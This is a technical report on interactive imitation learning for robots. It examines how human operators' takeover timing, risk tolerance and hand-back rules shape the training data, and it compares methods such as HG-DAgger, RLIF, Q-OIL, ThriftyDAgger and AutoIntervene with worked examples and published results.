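Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy trained to avoid takeovers has an incentive to stay out of such situations. Because it doesn't have to copy the operator's corrections, it could also outperform the operator.

In simulation, the team varied the operator's skill on two tasks, turning a pen with a robot hand and making a two-legged robot walk. The first column below gives the operator's approximate score as a percentage of a reference expert's, and the other columns give the trained policies' scores.

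| Task and operator's score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, takeovers after bad actions | RLIF, random takeovers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pen, 90% | 73 | 88 | 43 |
| Pen, 10% | 29 | 64 | 28 |
| Walking, 110% | 54 | 109 | 107 |
| Walking, 20% | 12 | 103 | 19 |

With the weak operator on the walking task, RLIF scored 103 when takeovers followed bad actions and 19 when they came at random. The operator's actions were poor, so the timing of the takeovers must have carried nearly all the useful information. With the strong operator, timing made almost no difference.

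With the strong operator, HG-DAgger scored 54 in the main comparison, but 113 when the operator took over at random with a probability of 85% at each step. Some of RLIF's advantage in that main comparison may therefore come from how little good driving HG-DAgger had to learn from.

These simulated operators responded immediately to single bad actions, so the experiments don't test how RLIF handles delay. Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real arm. After six rounds, which took about 20 minutes in total, the arm inserted a peg with a 1.5-millimeter tolerance in every test attempt. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts after seven rounds. But RLIF failed to learn in Teegavarapu and colleagues' simulated tasks with real supervisors, where it had only 8,000 to 12,000 steps of practice. Spreading blame backward from a single penalty can take a lot of experience. RLIF also has no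 other source of reward, which is why the lander in the earlier example could score well by hovering.

### Rewarding the human's actions instead

Q-OIL, the method by Teegavarapu and colleagues, gives a small bonus to each action the human takes, so that the robot tries similar actions when it practices. It doesn't penalize the robot for a takeover, and it gives a separate reward for completing the task. A bonus suits the corrections the team had observed, which were often clumsy but tended to point in a useful direction.

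Reinforcement learning uses a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward an action leads to. Because the robot's mistake leads to a takeover, which leads to bonuses, the critic can learn to assign the mistake a high value.

Suppose finishing the task is worth 1, each human action earns a bonus of 0.1, and each step of delay reduces a reward by 1%. A mistake prompts the human to take over for 10 steps. Once the policy has learned to act as the human did after the mistake, a single critic would credit the mistake with about 0.95 in future bonuses. That is almost as much as the reward for finishing the task, so the robot would learn to make such mistakes.

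Q-OIL prevents this with two critics:

task critic's target = task reward + γ × task critic's value of the next step

optimistic critic's target = task reward + bonus + γ × task critic's value of the next step

Here γ (gamma) is the discount, 0.99 in the example. The optimistic critic guides the policy. It adds the bonus for the current action, but takes the value of everything afterwards from the task critic, which includes no bonuses. Each human action therefore gains 0.1, and the mistake before the takeover gains nothing. The mistake is blamed only if it makes finishing the task slower or less likely. The policy also imitates the human's actions directly, but with a low weight.

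The team illustrated this on a 20-by-20 grid, where a program had to reach a goal with occasional help. With one critic, the bonus spread to every square the program had visited, and the program got stuck. It reached the goal when two critics were used. In simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL's success was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the one-critic version failed when the bonus was large.

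Teegavarapu and colleagues expect the bonus to fade by itself, because takeovers become rarer as the robot improves, so a smaller share of the stored steps carries a bonus. It may not fade much in a short training run. On one of their real tasks, the human was in control for 18% of all training steps.

Q-OIL was tested on a real Franka arm that had to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Success was 10 to 50% higher than with the other methods, and human effort was almost 30% lower. One person supervised all the training.

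Their last experiment used a pretrained VLA on a two-armed robot. The VLA itself stayed fixed, and a smaller network learned to adjust its actions. The comparison method, BC+RL, also combined imitation with reinforcement learning but gave no bonus:

| Task | Full success, BC+RL | Full success, Q-OIL | Human control in training, BC+RL | Human control in training, Q-OIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
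| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The backpack result comes from 30 attempts per method, so luck in the test attempts can't explain a gap of 15 successes to none. The coffee result comes from only 10 attempts per method, and a gap the size of the one observed would turn up about 18% of the time even if both policies were equally good. Each method also seems to have had only one training run per task, and training runs of the same method can differ a lot.

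In simulation, Q-OIL's advantage was largest when the operator was weak, while HG-DAgger and other imitation methods were competitive when the operator was perfect. Q-OIL also needs a reliable signal that the task has succeeded, because it can identify the robot's mistakes only from the task reward. In the pen task, a trained classifier checked whether the pen was in the bowl. It is harder to check automatically whether a shirt is neatly folded, so a person might have to judge every attempt.

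## How does the operator's judgment of risk select the training data?

A state enters HG-DAgger's training data only if the robot reaches it and the operator is in control there. The operator's tolerance for risk affects both conditions, because a takeover starts the recording of human labels and changes where the robot goes next.

### The selection formula

Let v(x) be the visit rate of state x, meaning the share of all supervised time that the robot spends there. Let g(x) be the share of that time during which the human is in control, and let G be the human's share of control over the whole session. Then

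share of the new labels that come from x = v(x) × g(x) / G

The product v(x) × g(x) is the probability that a random moment falls in state x with the human in control. Dividing it by G gives the probability of state x among human-controlled moments, the only ones HG-DAgger keeps.

Suppose a folding robot spends 2% of a session on twisted sleeves and 40% on smooth folds. The operator is in control for half of the time on twisted sleeves, 1% of the time on smooth folds, and 5% of the session overall. Twisted sleeves then supply 20% of the labels and smooth folds supply 8%, although the robot spends twenty times as long on smooth folds.

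Kelly and colleagues define a gate that is either 0 or 1 in each state. In this report, g(x) can be anywhere between 0 and 1, because an operator may leave the robot alone on one visit to a state and be in control on the next.

The visit rate also depends on the gate, because the robot and the operator together determine where the robot goes. An earlier takeover changes the visit rate of every state that would have come later in the run.

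Engineers can undo only part of this selection afterwards by weighting the data. If the operator is in control on one in ten visits to a state, the engineers could count each label from that state ten times. But if the operator is never in control there, g(x) is zero and there is no label to count. Weighting also can't add states that the robot would reach only without supervision.

### Two operators in one lane

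Suppose a car drifts outward by 0.1 meters per time step under its policy. A cautious operator takes over when the car is 0.5 meters off center, and a tolerant one waits until it is 1.0 meter off. Both steer back at the same speed and return control at the center. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the cars were 1.5 meters wide and the lanes 3 meters, so a car's side would reach the edge of the lane at an offset of 0.75 meters. The tolerant operator would let the car's side cross that edge by 0.25 meters.

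The table counts visits and human labels over 200 steps with each operator:

| State of the car | Cautious: visits | Cautious: labels | Tolerant: visits | Tolerant: labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the center | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1–0.4 m, drifting out | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.5 m, drifting out | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.9 m, drifting out | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 1.0 m, drifting out | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
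| 0.5–0.9 m, coming back | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1–0.4 m, coming back | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

Each operator is in control half the time and supplies 100 labels, but the labels cover different situations. The cautious operator's data contain nothing beyond 0.5 meters. If a gust of wind later pushes the car to 0.8 meters, a policy trained on those data has no examples from that distance.

The tolerant operator's car passes through offsets of 0.6 to 0.9 meters 40 times on its way out from the center, but the robot is in control then, so none of those passes produces a label. All the labels at these offsets come from the way back, when the car already points toward the center and the operator only has to hold the wheel nearly straight.

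Neither operator labels a car that is 0.7 meters off center and drifting outward. The cautious operator takes over before the car gets there, so the visit rate is zero, while the tolerant operator lets the car keep driving in that state, so g(x) is zero.

A policy that receives the car's heading would have to guess what to do there. Without the heading, the policy couldn't tell an outgoing car from a returning one. It would learn from the tolerant operator's labels to hold the wheel straight at 0.7 meters, so an outgoing car would keep drifting.

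The new policy can also learn to drift as far as the operator allowed before correcting. If it copies the labels exactly and keeps drifting where there are no labels, it will weave up to 0.5 meters from the center after training with the cautious operator and up to 1.0 meter after training with the tolerant one. Initial demonstrations of straight driving could stop the drift near the center, but they would rarely include a car 0.7 meters out.

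### Missing dangers and crowded bottlenecks

When an operator is better at preventing danger, the recordings contain fewer examples of it, but the trained policy will eventually run without that operator.

Labels accumulate at bottlenecks, the parts of a task that demand precision, because the robot often fails there and the operator often takes over. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, the paper that introduced IWR, treats this as useful curation. It models the operator as choosing a distribution q of runs for the training data that maximizes

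average of log R over the runs in q − KL(q, p)

R is the total reward of a run, and p is the distribution of runs that the policy produces by itself. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as q departs from p. The best q weights each run in proportion to p × R, so a run counts for more if the policy produces it more often or it earns more reward.

This describes an operator who takes over only where that raises the reward enough to justify overriding the robot. A nervous operator, however, may take over when a car has drifted 0.5 meters, even if it would have corrected itself at 0.6. The operator's labels then accumulate in situations that make them nervous, whether or not the robot needs help there.

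Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, recorded where operators intervened over four rounds of HG-DAgger. In one task, a two-armed mobile robot packed books into a basket. By the fourth round, operators rarely had to help it pick up a book, but they still often took over when it picked up the basket, possibly because both grippers had to line up with the handles. In a breakfast task, operators intervened less often over time when the robot opened a drawer and grasped the first piece of bread, but they still had to correct its grasp of a second, smaller piece.

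This concentration seems to have helped. Across eight tasks, the starting policies succeeded in 25.6% of attempts on average. Adding 100 full demonstrations raised this to 58.3%, and adding 100 corrected runs raised it to 93.9%, even though HG-DAgger used only the human-controlled parts of those runs.

The concentration also shifts as the policy changes. In two simulated tasks, the team compared four rounds of 25 corrected runs with a single batch of 100 collected from the starting policy. Compared with the single batch, retraining between rounds raised final success from 89.2% to 92.8% on one task and from 80.0% to 90.0% on the other. The second gain is less certain than it looks, because the single-batch results had a standard deviation of 14.8 points. The IWR team found a gain of about seven points from repeated rounds on its coffee task and no significant difference on its threading task.

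### The doubt threshold inherits the operator's tolerance

HG-DAgger computes its doubt threshold τ from the policy's doubt at the most recent takeovers, so an operator who waits longer will usually produce a higher τ. Suppose the policy's doubt is 0.02 when the car is 0.5 meters off center and 0.06 at 1.0 meter. A cautious operator who takes over at 0.5 meters produces a τ of 0.02, and a tolerant operator who waits until 1.0 meter produces a τ of 0.06. If the doubt is 0.035 at 0.7 meters, the estimated permitted set excludes that state under the first threshold and includes it under the second.

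Pooling the logs still leaves τ dependent on how often each operator takes over and when each one drives. The cautious operator takes over twice as often in the same driving time, so if the two alternate, τ is about 0.033. If they work separate shifts of equal length, all the takeovers in the last quarter of the log come from whoever drove last, so τ could be 0.02 or 0.06 depending on the order.

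The good match Kelly and colleagues found between τ and the real obstacles therefore depends partly on their driver's tolerance for risk. A more relaxed driver would have produced a higher τ, which could have marked dangerous areas as safe.

### Combining data from several operators

Different takeover thresholds don't necessarily produce conflicting labels in HG-DAgger. The cautious operator labels an outgoing car at 0.5 meters and the tolerant one labels it at 1.0 meter, so their combined labels cover more positions than either operator's alone.

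The two operators' data can conflict in methods that also learn from the robot's own actions. If EIL marks the four steps before each takeover as bad, it marks drifting outward at 0.1 to 0.4 meters as bad with the cautious operator and as good enough with the tolerant one. EIL then requires the cost of the same action to be both above and below its boundary, which is impossible.

When the car is drifting outward at 0.5 meters, the pooled data contain 20 human turns from the cautious operator's sessions and 10 robot actions from the tolerant operator's. IWR would average these actions, so if the human turns were 6 degrees and the robot was going straight, the learned correction would be 4 degrees.

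Keeping the robot's actions in the training data can do far more damage than this. When Ai and colleagues trained on everything they had recorded in a simulated strawberry-picking task, the final policy succeeded in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 92.8% for HG-DAgger. On a task with a fridge and a radio, the two methods were almost equal, at 88.0% and 90.0%.

Operators may also correct the same mistake in different ways. In the recordings that Teegavarapu and colleagues analyzed, human corrections differed systematically from what the policy eventually learned to do, though both usually succeeded. They attribute this to the tasks having several workable solutions. Even two operators with the same takeover threshold could therefore teach a robot to grasp the same can from opposite sides.

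### How much operators differ

Ai and colleagues had three people with different amounts of remote-control experience supervise a robot arm as it learned to hang a mug. Each supervised 25 attempts per round for three rounds:

| Operator | Share of time in control, first round | Share of time in control, all three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| B | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| C | 16.4% | 14.7% |

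Operator B was in control for more than twice as much of the first round as the others. The gap mostly closed in the second and third rounds. If the rounds were about equally long, B was in control for roughly 13% of that time, compared with 10% for A and 14% for C. B may have become faster or more tolerant, but B's policy also had more correction data to learn from after the first round.

These shares don't measure risk tolerance directly, because an operator can spend a long time in control by taking over early, steering slowly, or handing back late. In the lane example, both operators are in control exactly half the time even though their thresholds differ.

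The tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the takeover threshold, because all participants watched the same recorded behavior. Novices intervened earliest and varied less in their timing. Expertise also affected where participants placed the waypoint that redirected the robot. A company that hires novices would therefore collect earlier corrections with different waypoints.

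It is harder to show how much these differences affect the trained policy. On the IWR team's coffee task, HG-DAgger's final success rates had a spread of 10.1 points across three operators. The spread was only 3.5 points for policies trained on the operators' initial demonstrations, so the interventions may have added variation. But the spread on the threading task was 8.1 points with a single operator, so chance differences between training runs could account for much of both figures.

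People differ in ordinary demonstrations too. *TRIP-Bag* (2026), about a portable remote-control system for two robot arms, reports that each participant brought the arms together in a different part of the workspace when splitting an egg. One person's meeting point also shifted between locations, largely because the height and placement of the equipment changed their posture. The paper presents this variety as an advantage because diverse demonstrations can make a policy more robust.

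Policies can also pick up an operator's inefficient habits. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer team trained policies on demonstrations that contained detours. The policies reproduced about 90% of the extra distance but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. When 80% of the data contained detours, the robot took 29% longer. So an operator who brings a gripper back by a roundabout route may teach the robot that route.

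### When one operator changes

An operator's behavior may change over weeks of work. The Maniformer team followed six people collecting ordinary demonstrations. Over five to seven weeks, their output rose from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030, and the gap between the fastest and slowest narrowed from a factor of about 2.2 to about 1.3. These figures measure skill, but skill could also affect the takeover threshold, because an operator who can recover from a bigger mistake can safely wait longer.

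Growing trust could also make an operator wait longer before taking over. The evidence for this is mixed, since participants in Wang and colleagues' study corrected a competent robot sooner than an incompetent one. But if the cautious operator in the lane example did relax, from 0.5 to 1.0 meter, takeovers would fall by half with no change in the policy. A team that counts takeovers would then wrongly conclude that the policy had improved. Ai and colleagues avoided this problem by also testing their policies without human help.

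If the operator became less strict during training, HG-DAgger's policy and its doubt threshold, τ, would also be inconsistent with each other. The training set keeps the strict early labels, while τ reflects only the relaxed late takeovers. The policy might then turn back at 0.5 meters while τ allowed 1.0 meter.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, developed a method called ConformalDAgger for experts who change how they do the task. Around each action the robot proposes, the software draws an interval that should contain the expert's action about 90% of the time. When the expert provides a label, the software adjusts the interval's half-width q:

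new q = q + (γ / p) × (miss − α)

Here miss is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The target miss rate α is 0.1, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of getting a label at that moment. If γ is 1 centimeter and p is 0.2, a miss widens the interval by 4.5 centimeters on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.5. Nine hits cancel one miss, which keeps the miss rate near 10%. When the interval grows past a fixed limit, the robot asks for help.

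Dividing by p, the probability that the expert gives a label, corrects for selection by giving more weight to labels from moments when the expert rarely gives them. The method bounds the long-run miss rate, but the bound weakens as p shrinks and guarantees nothing where p is zero.

In simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to a goal, and after several sessions the expert switched to a different goal. The expert's share of control rose from about 20% to 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which hands control to the expert when its networks' predictions differ. The policies trained with ConformalDAgger then came closer to the expert's new behavior. The robot also kept only its latest 300 examples, so labels for the old goal gradually dropped out of training.

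When the goal moved in three smaller steps, ConformalDAgger queried the expert more often than EnsembleDAgger after the second step, and about as often after the first and third. The two methods performed similarly when the expert never changed.

The team also tested a real arm that wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. The arm had learned from 50 straight wipes before the expert switched to a zigzag. With ConformalDAgger, it requested more help and learned a clearer zigzag than with EnsembleDAgger.

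These experiments changed what the expert did but kept the rule for taking over fixed. The human stepped in with a 20% probability at every moment, so g(x) was the same everywhere except when the robot asked for help. An operator who relaxes the takeover threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 meter may still steer as before once in control. The labels would then give ConformalDAgger little evidence of the change.

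### Ways to control the selection

A team could tell its operators when to take over, for example when a wheel touches the lane marking. Korkmaz and Bıyık gave no instructions on how often to intervene. Wang and colleagues also left this to their participants, but promised them extra pay for each successful trial. This may have made the participants less willing to let the robot fail. Neither study tested whether instructions or pay changed the takeovers. When Zhu and colleagues gave operators target levels of tolerance, the operators didn't keep to them reliably, so a team should also record what its operators do.

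Giving every operator the same threshold makes the data consistent but can leave the same gap in every session. In the lane example, deliberately varying the threshold would be better. If the software chose a different takeover point for each of ten drifts, from 0.1 to 1.0 meter, the operator would label a car drifting outward once at every offset. This would take only 110 steps of driving, with the operator in control for 55 of them. Some takeovers would be earlier or later than is best for learning, and on a real road the late ones might be too dangerous.

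Calibration sessions could measure differences between operators before they affect the data. Jiang and colleagues' method would work well for this because everyone watches the same recordings and indicates when they would step in. Repeating the session every few weeks would show whether someone's threshold for stepping in had changed, because the robot's behavior in the recordings stays the same. Korkmaz and Bıyık used a simpler preparation, showing each participant three runs of the starting policy so that they knew what the robot could do. No experiment seems to have tested whether calibration leads to better policies.

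Recording who intervened also helps. Ai and colleagues' system already labels every frame as a demonstration, an intervention, one of the 15 frames before an intervention, or ordinary robot control. It also stores both the action the robot carried out and the one its policy proposed. Adding the operator's name and the date would let engineers compute a separate τ for each person, check whether one person supplies most of the labels at a bottleneck, and give each operator equal weight in training.

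Simulation can supply examples of dangers that every operator prevents, which none of the above does. A team can let the simulated car drift to 1.5 meters without risk and ask the operator to recover from there. The setup in Ai and colleagues' simulated experiments could help study how operators' timing affects the data. A human decided when to take over and hand back, while a program carried out the correction. If several operators used the same program, any difference in the resulting data would come from their timing and not from how well they steer.

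Another option is to add disturbances during the demonstrations. In the lane example, the software would push the car off course while the person drives, and the person would steer back from positions they would normally avoid. *Adaptor* (2026), a paper on robots that assist people who steer them remotely, describes matching the size of such disturbances to the trained policy's typical errors. It presents the disturbances as an alternative to online corrections, which burden the supervisor and can put the hardware at risk, and reports that they help the system work with unfamiliar operators. The size of the pushes then determines which offsets get labels, however cautious the driver is. But if the pushes are based on an early policy's errors, they may miss the mistakes a later policy makes.

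## When should control go back to the robot?

Control should usually go back once the policy can continue from the robot's current state, which may be well after the immediate danger has passed. An operator can't directly see whether the policy is ready, so some teams use a fixed procedure or a software rule instead of the operator's judgment. The choice determines how many human actions the recording contains, where the robot resumes, and whether the operator has to take over again a moment later.

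### Four ways to end an intervention

Suppose a robot hangs up a shirt in five stages of 100 steps each. It lifts a hanger off a rack, passes it to its other gripper, pushes it into one side of the collar, pushes it into the other side, and hangs the shirt on the rack. During the third stage, the hanger catches in the fabric. The operator needs 30 steps to pull it free and 100 more to do that stage properly.

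| When the human's turn ends | Human actions | What the robot does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As soon as the hanger is free | 30 | Retries the third stage |
| After the third stage | 130 | Starts the fourth stage from where the operator left the shirt |
| At the end of the task | 330 | Starts a new run |
| After the third stage, and the run ends there | 130 | Starts a new run |

In HG-DAgger, the operator may choose any of the first three. Kelly and colleagues ask only that the operator bring the robot to a safe and stable state before handing back control.

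Handing control back as soon as the hanger is free is risky because the robot retries the stage with the same policy that just failed, and it may catch the fabric again. The recording would then contain several examples of freeing a hanger and none of inserting one. The operator on the two-position road made the same mistake by letting go at the center. Driving for one more step would have supplied the missing label.

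In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the expert finishes the task after every takeover, so the robot can't fail again in the same run and nobody has to judge whether it is ready to resume. But in the shirt example, 200 of the 330 human actions belong to the fourth and fifth stages, which the robot might have managed alone. If the robot's weak point is the last stage, finishing the task adds no unnecessary human actions.

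### Recover, correct and stop

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, use the last procedure in the table, with two rules for the operator:

1. Recover, then correct. The operator first returns the robot to a familiar state, like those in the earlier part of the demonstrations, and then completes the current stage.
2. End the run after the intervention.

Recovery can mean undoing progress, such as pulling the hanger all the way out of the collar, so that the robot can try again. A human expert working efficiently might instead continue from the awkward position. Hu and colleagues argue that going back is easier to learn, because a hanger can be in many acceptable positions above a shirt but in very few once it is properly inserted.

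Suppose an attempt at the third stage succeeds 60% of the time, and the robot recovers from 90% of its failures. With up to three attempts, its chance of success is

0.6 + (0.4 × 0.9) × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.9)² × 0.6 ≈ 89%

This assumes that the attempts are independent. A robot that misjudges a particular collar may miss it in the same way every time.

The team's software overlays the camera image with a heatmap of where the grippers were most often in the original demonstrations, so operators can see where to go back to.

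Ending the run prevents the later stages from starting in states that the human helped create. If the operator has just set the hanger neatly in the collar, the fourth stage begins from a position that the policy may rarely reach by itself, and corrections collected from there may not help it much. Hu and colleagues would rather have the human focus on the early stages until the robot can get through them alone.

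The drawback is that the late stages get little new data at first. If the robot completes each stage half the time, only about 6% of runs reach the fifth stage without help. At 90% per stage, about 66% do. Until the success rate rises, the robot has to learn the late stages from the initial demonstrations. Each intervention also requires resetting the scene, which the team's data budget leaves out because it counts only recorded frames.

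The team tested the rules on a simulated assembly task. Without the first rule, operators recorded three to ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery, and the share of recovery frames fell sharply in later rounds. With the rule, they recorded one or two frames of correction per frame of recovery. For the same amount of data, ending the run after each intervention also improved the policy more than letting the robot continue.

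On a real two-armed robot, a policy trained on five hours of RaC data hung up the shirt in 78.3% of 60 attempts. Hu and colleagues compare this with an earlier system that reached 75.0% using about 89 hours of demonstrations. The two systems used different robots and policies, so the whole difference can't be attributed to RaC. In a fairer comparison, on Hu and colleagues' own robot, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as adding full demonstrations and consistently outperformed HG-DAgger.

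### Separate thresholds for taking and returning control

Software can also decide when the human's turn ends. The simplest rule gives the human control whenever a risk score is above a threshold and returns it when the score falls below. But a score that hovers near the threshold makes control flip back and forth. The table shows who is in control for six successive scores:

| Risk score | One threshold, 0.5 | Human takes over above 0.5, robot resumes below 0.2 |
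| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.48 | Robot | Robot |
| 0.52 | Human | Human |
| 0.47 | Robot | Human |
| 0.53 | Human | Human |
| 0.45 | Robot | Human |
| 0.15 | Robot | Robot |

Using two thresholds instead of one reduces the number of times control switches between the operator and the robot from four to two. Engineers call this two-threshold approach hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it to avoid switching a heater on and off every few seconds.

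The second rule keeps the human in control for four steps instead of two, so it saves effort only if switching is costly. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the human as

burden = number of interventions × (L + human actions per intervention)

where L is the time lost in switching to the human and back, measured in steps. In the example, one threshold costs 2 × (L + 1) and two thresholds cost L + 4. The costs are equal when L is 2. If each round trip costs 10 steps, because the operator has to look up from other work and grasp the controls, the burden falls from 22 to 14. The example treats the scores as fixed, but in practice they depend on who is in control.

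*LazyDAgger* uses a higher threshold for calling the supervisor than for returning control to the robot. The software calls the supervisor when it predicts that their action would differ from the robot's by more than the higher threshold. During the intervention, it measures the actual difference and returns control when that falls below the lower threshold.

An earlier method, SafeDAgger, uses the same threshold to give the operator control and to return it to the robot, and it tends to return control too early. LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches between robot and operator than SafeDAgger on three simulated control tasks, an average reduction of 60%. On a real robot that manipulated fabric, LazyDAgger made 21 switches, compared with 53 for SafeDAgger. The policy trained with LazyDAgger succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts, and the one trained with SafeDAgger succeeded in 2 of 10.

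In most of the tests, though, the supervisor performed more actions with LazyDAgger, as expected from the burden formula. The method is therefore more attractive when switching is slow than when it is nearly instant. The extra human actions may also explain some of the improvement in the policy.

ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues' later method, returns control only if two conditions hold:

- The squared difference between the robot's proposed action and the human's is below a threshold.
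- The robot's estimated risk of failure is below a threshold that is stricter than the one for calling the human.

The software estimates risk as 1 minus the robot's discounted chance of reaching the goal. This estimate can be badly wrong in unfamiliar states, so agreement between the two actions helps check that the robot is in a familiar state. Agreement alone wouldn't be enough, because two similar actions can have very different results when a peg is about to enter a hole.

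Both exit thresholds come from data. The limit on disagreement is the average difference between the trained policy's actions and the human's in states where the human was in control. The limit on risk is the median risk of all the states the robot has visited. If the team wants the robot to ask for help in about 1% of states, the robot calls for help because of risk only in the riskiest 1% of states, and it gets control back only in the safer half.

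The limit can be set somewhere other than the median, and a lower limit makes interventions longer. Because the chance of success is discounted, a state far from the goal looks slightly riskier than an equally safe one close to it, so the rule could keep the human in control longer near the start of a task.

### Deciding whether the policy is ready

During a recovery, the difference between the human's action and the robot's can be a misleading guide to when to return control. A person may free a hanger by pulling it left while the policy would pull it right, and both may work. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that human corrections often differed from what a successful policy would do, so an exit rule that requires agreement could keep the human in control for a long time.

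Tang and Zhi compare the policy's proposal with past successes instead. Their system, AutoIntervene, stores the images and actions from all the runs that trained the current policy. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps predicting its next actions without moving the robot. The software looks for stored moments that resemble the current camera images and checks whether the proposed action chunk resembles the actions taken then. If both match well enough in two successive checks, the robot gets control back.

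The search covers the whole task, because the operator may have advanced the task or undone part of it. Once the robot is in control, the search covers only the next part of the task, so that a similar-looking moment from another stage can't make a wrong action seem right.

AutoIntervene also has a stricter standard for returning control to the robot than for letting the robot keep it. Tang and Zhi set the thresholds by scoring the policy on successful expert runs held out of training. While the robot is driving the arms, a proposal counts against it if either score is in the worst 5% of the range from those runs. For the robot to regain control, its proposal has to be outside the worst 30% on both scores.

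The researchers tested hand-backs on a box-opening task. In ten runs, they moved the box 5 centimeters so that the robot missed the lid. The operator then put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid, at which point the software was supposed to return control to the robot. The comparison included RND-DAgger, which scores how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and uses the same threshold for giving control to the operator and returning it to the robot. It returns control after the score has stayed below the threshold for a set number of checks.

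| Method | Chances to hand back that it took correctly | Share of its hand-backs that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% |
| AutoIntervene without the action comparison | 56% | 56% |
| LazyDAgger, adapted | 0% | No hand-backs |
| RND-DAgger, 5 checks | 0% | 0% |
| RND-DAgger, 30 checks | 75% | 12% |

The adapted LazyDAgger never returned control to the robot, because the operator's actions and the policy's proposals stayed too far apart during recovery. RND-DAgger returned control too soon. Its score could cross the same threshold again shortly after the robot resumed, which gave control back to the operator. Waiting for 30 low scores delayed the return to the robot but did not prevent these reversals.

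The result without the action comparison shows that a familiar camera view isn't enough to justify returning control to the robot. The policy can still propose the wrong movement when the box looks right in the camera images.

The test covered one failure on one task, and Tang and Zhi adapted the competing methods to a type of policy that those methods weren't built for. The result supports using separate criteria for the two switches, but AutoIntervene's perfect score may not carry over to messier failures. AutoIntervene's standard also depends on what is in memory, so it could keep a person in control during a good recovery that looks new.

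### Early and late hand-backs

An operator who hands back control too early may have to take over again immediately, while one who waits too long records behavior that the robot already has. Tang and Zhi blame late hand-backs for the lower success of manual switching in their experiments.

The results for single tasks fit this explanation only in part:

| Task | Success, manual | Success, automatic | Operator time, manual | Operator time, automatic |
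| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking apart a pegged object | 56% | 72% | 287 s | 127 s |
| Packing a towel in a bag | 36% | 60% | 267 s | 171 s |
| Folding a towel | 100% | 96% | 145 s | 140 s |
| Packing a towel in a box | 60% | 84% | 83 s | 112 s |

On the first two tasks, automatic switching gave shorter interventions and better policies, as expected if manual hand-backs came too late. But when the robot packed a towel in a box, the operator spent more time in control with automatic switching, and success was still 24 points higher. Operators keeping control too long under manual switching can't explain that gap. Perhaps the manual hand-backs came too early on this task, or the software chose better moments to take over. For both methods, the published first-round times for this task are identical to those for folding a towel, which may be a copying error.

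When an operator hands control back late, the recording includes easy behavior that the team can cut if they can recognize it, as with an early takeover. An early hand-back is harder to repair because nobody recorded the human doing the next part. When the operator is unsure, keeping control for a short extra stretch is therefore safer than handing it back too early.

Showing operators the policy's next planned movement before they hand back control would reduce the guesswork. The extended-reality preview in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* does this, which gives the operator some of the information that AutoIntervene's software uses. In *UniIntervene++ (2026)*, a trained agent, rather than a person, chooses between the policy and automated helpers.

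### What can go wrong at the switch

Even a well-timed switch can make the robot jerk. When an operator takes over, the fingers of a robot hand can jump to match the operator's, which Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a gesture jump in *Hand-in-the-Loop*. If the robot's index finger is bent by 80 degrees around a drill and the operator's by 50, the robot's finger opens by 30 degrees and the drill may fall.

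Their remedy is to copy changes in the operator's pose since the takeover:

robot's target = robot's pose at takeover + change in the operator's pose since then

The robot's hand stays still until the operator moves. If the operator bends the finger 5 degrees further, the robot's finger goes from 80 to 85 degrees. The full method applies this idea to the directions from the wrist to each fingertip. It also gives priority to closing the grip when the operator pinches, and keeps parts of the robot's hand from colliding.

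Compared with switching directly to ordinary remote control, this reduced jitter at the takeover by 99.8% and grasp failures by 87.5%. Policies trained on the corrections also did 19% better on average than policies trained on an equal duration of ordinary remote-controlled demonstrations. The corrections and demonstrations differed in both the interface used and the kind of data collected, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from smoother takeovers.

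Other systems avoid the mismatch in simpler ways. In Hu and colleagues' system, the operator holds a virtual-reality controller and presses a button to take over. The gripper then follows the controller's movement from wherever the two are at that moment. In Tang and Zhi's system, the operator holds a second pair of arms that follows the same commands as the robot while the policy is in control, so the two pairs are already aligned when the operator takes over.

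Handing back control creates another hazard when a policy outputs action chunks. Tang and Zhi's policy predicts 100 actions at a time and executes 30 per second, so a full chunk lasts about 3.3 seconds. If an operator takes over after one second, the chunk still has 2.3 seconds of movement left, planned for the robot's old position. If the robot resumed that movement after the intervention, and the actions were target joint angles, its arms would swing back toward where the trouble began.

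The software should therefore discard the rest of the old chunk and start from a prediction based on the current camera images. AutoIntervene already has such a prediction, because its policy keeps predicting during the intervention. The 96-robot system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* makes no predictions during an intervention, so the robot needs a new one before it can continue.

Li and colleagues also offer a shared-control mode that hands back the arms gradually. The system adds the speed of the operator's wrist to the policy's movement. When the operator stops moving, the addition fades to zero and only the policy's movement remains.

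### Which actions around a switch to keep

People often hesitate just after taking over, or move abruptly while they adjust to the robot's position. A policy trained on these moments may learn to do the same. Tang and Zhi store each intervention as a separate recording, so that no training example mixes the robot's actions with the human's.

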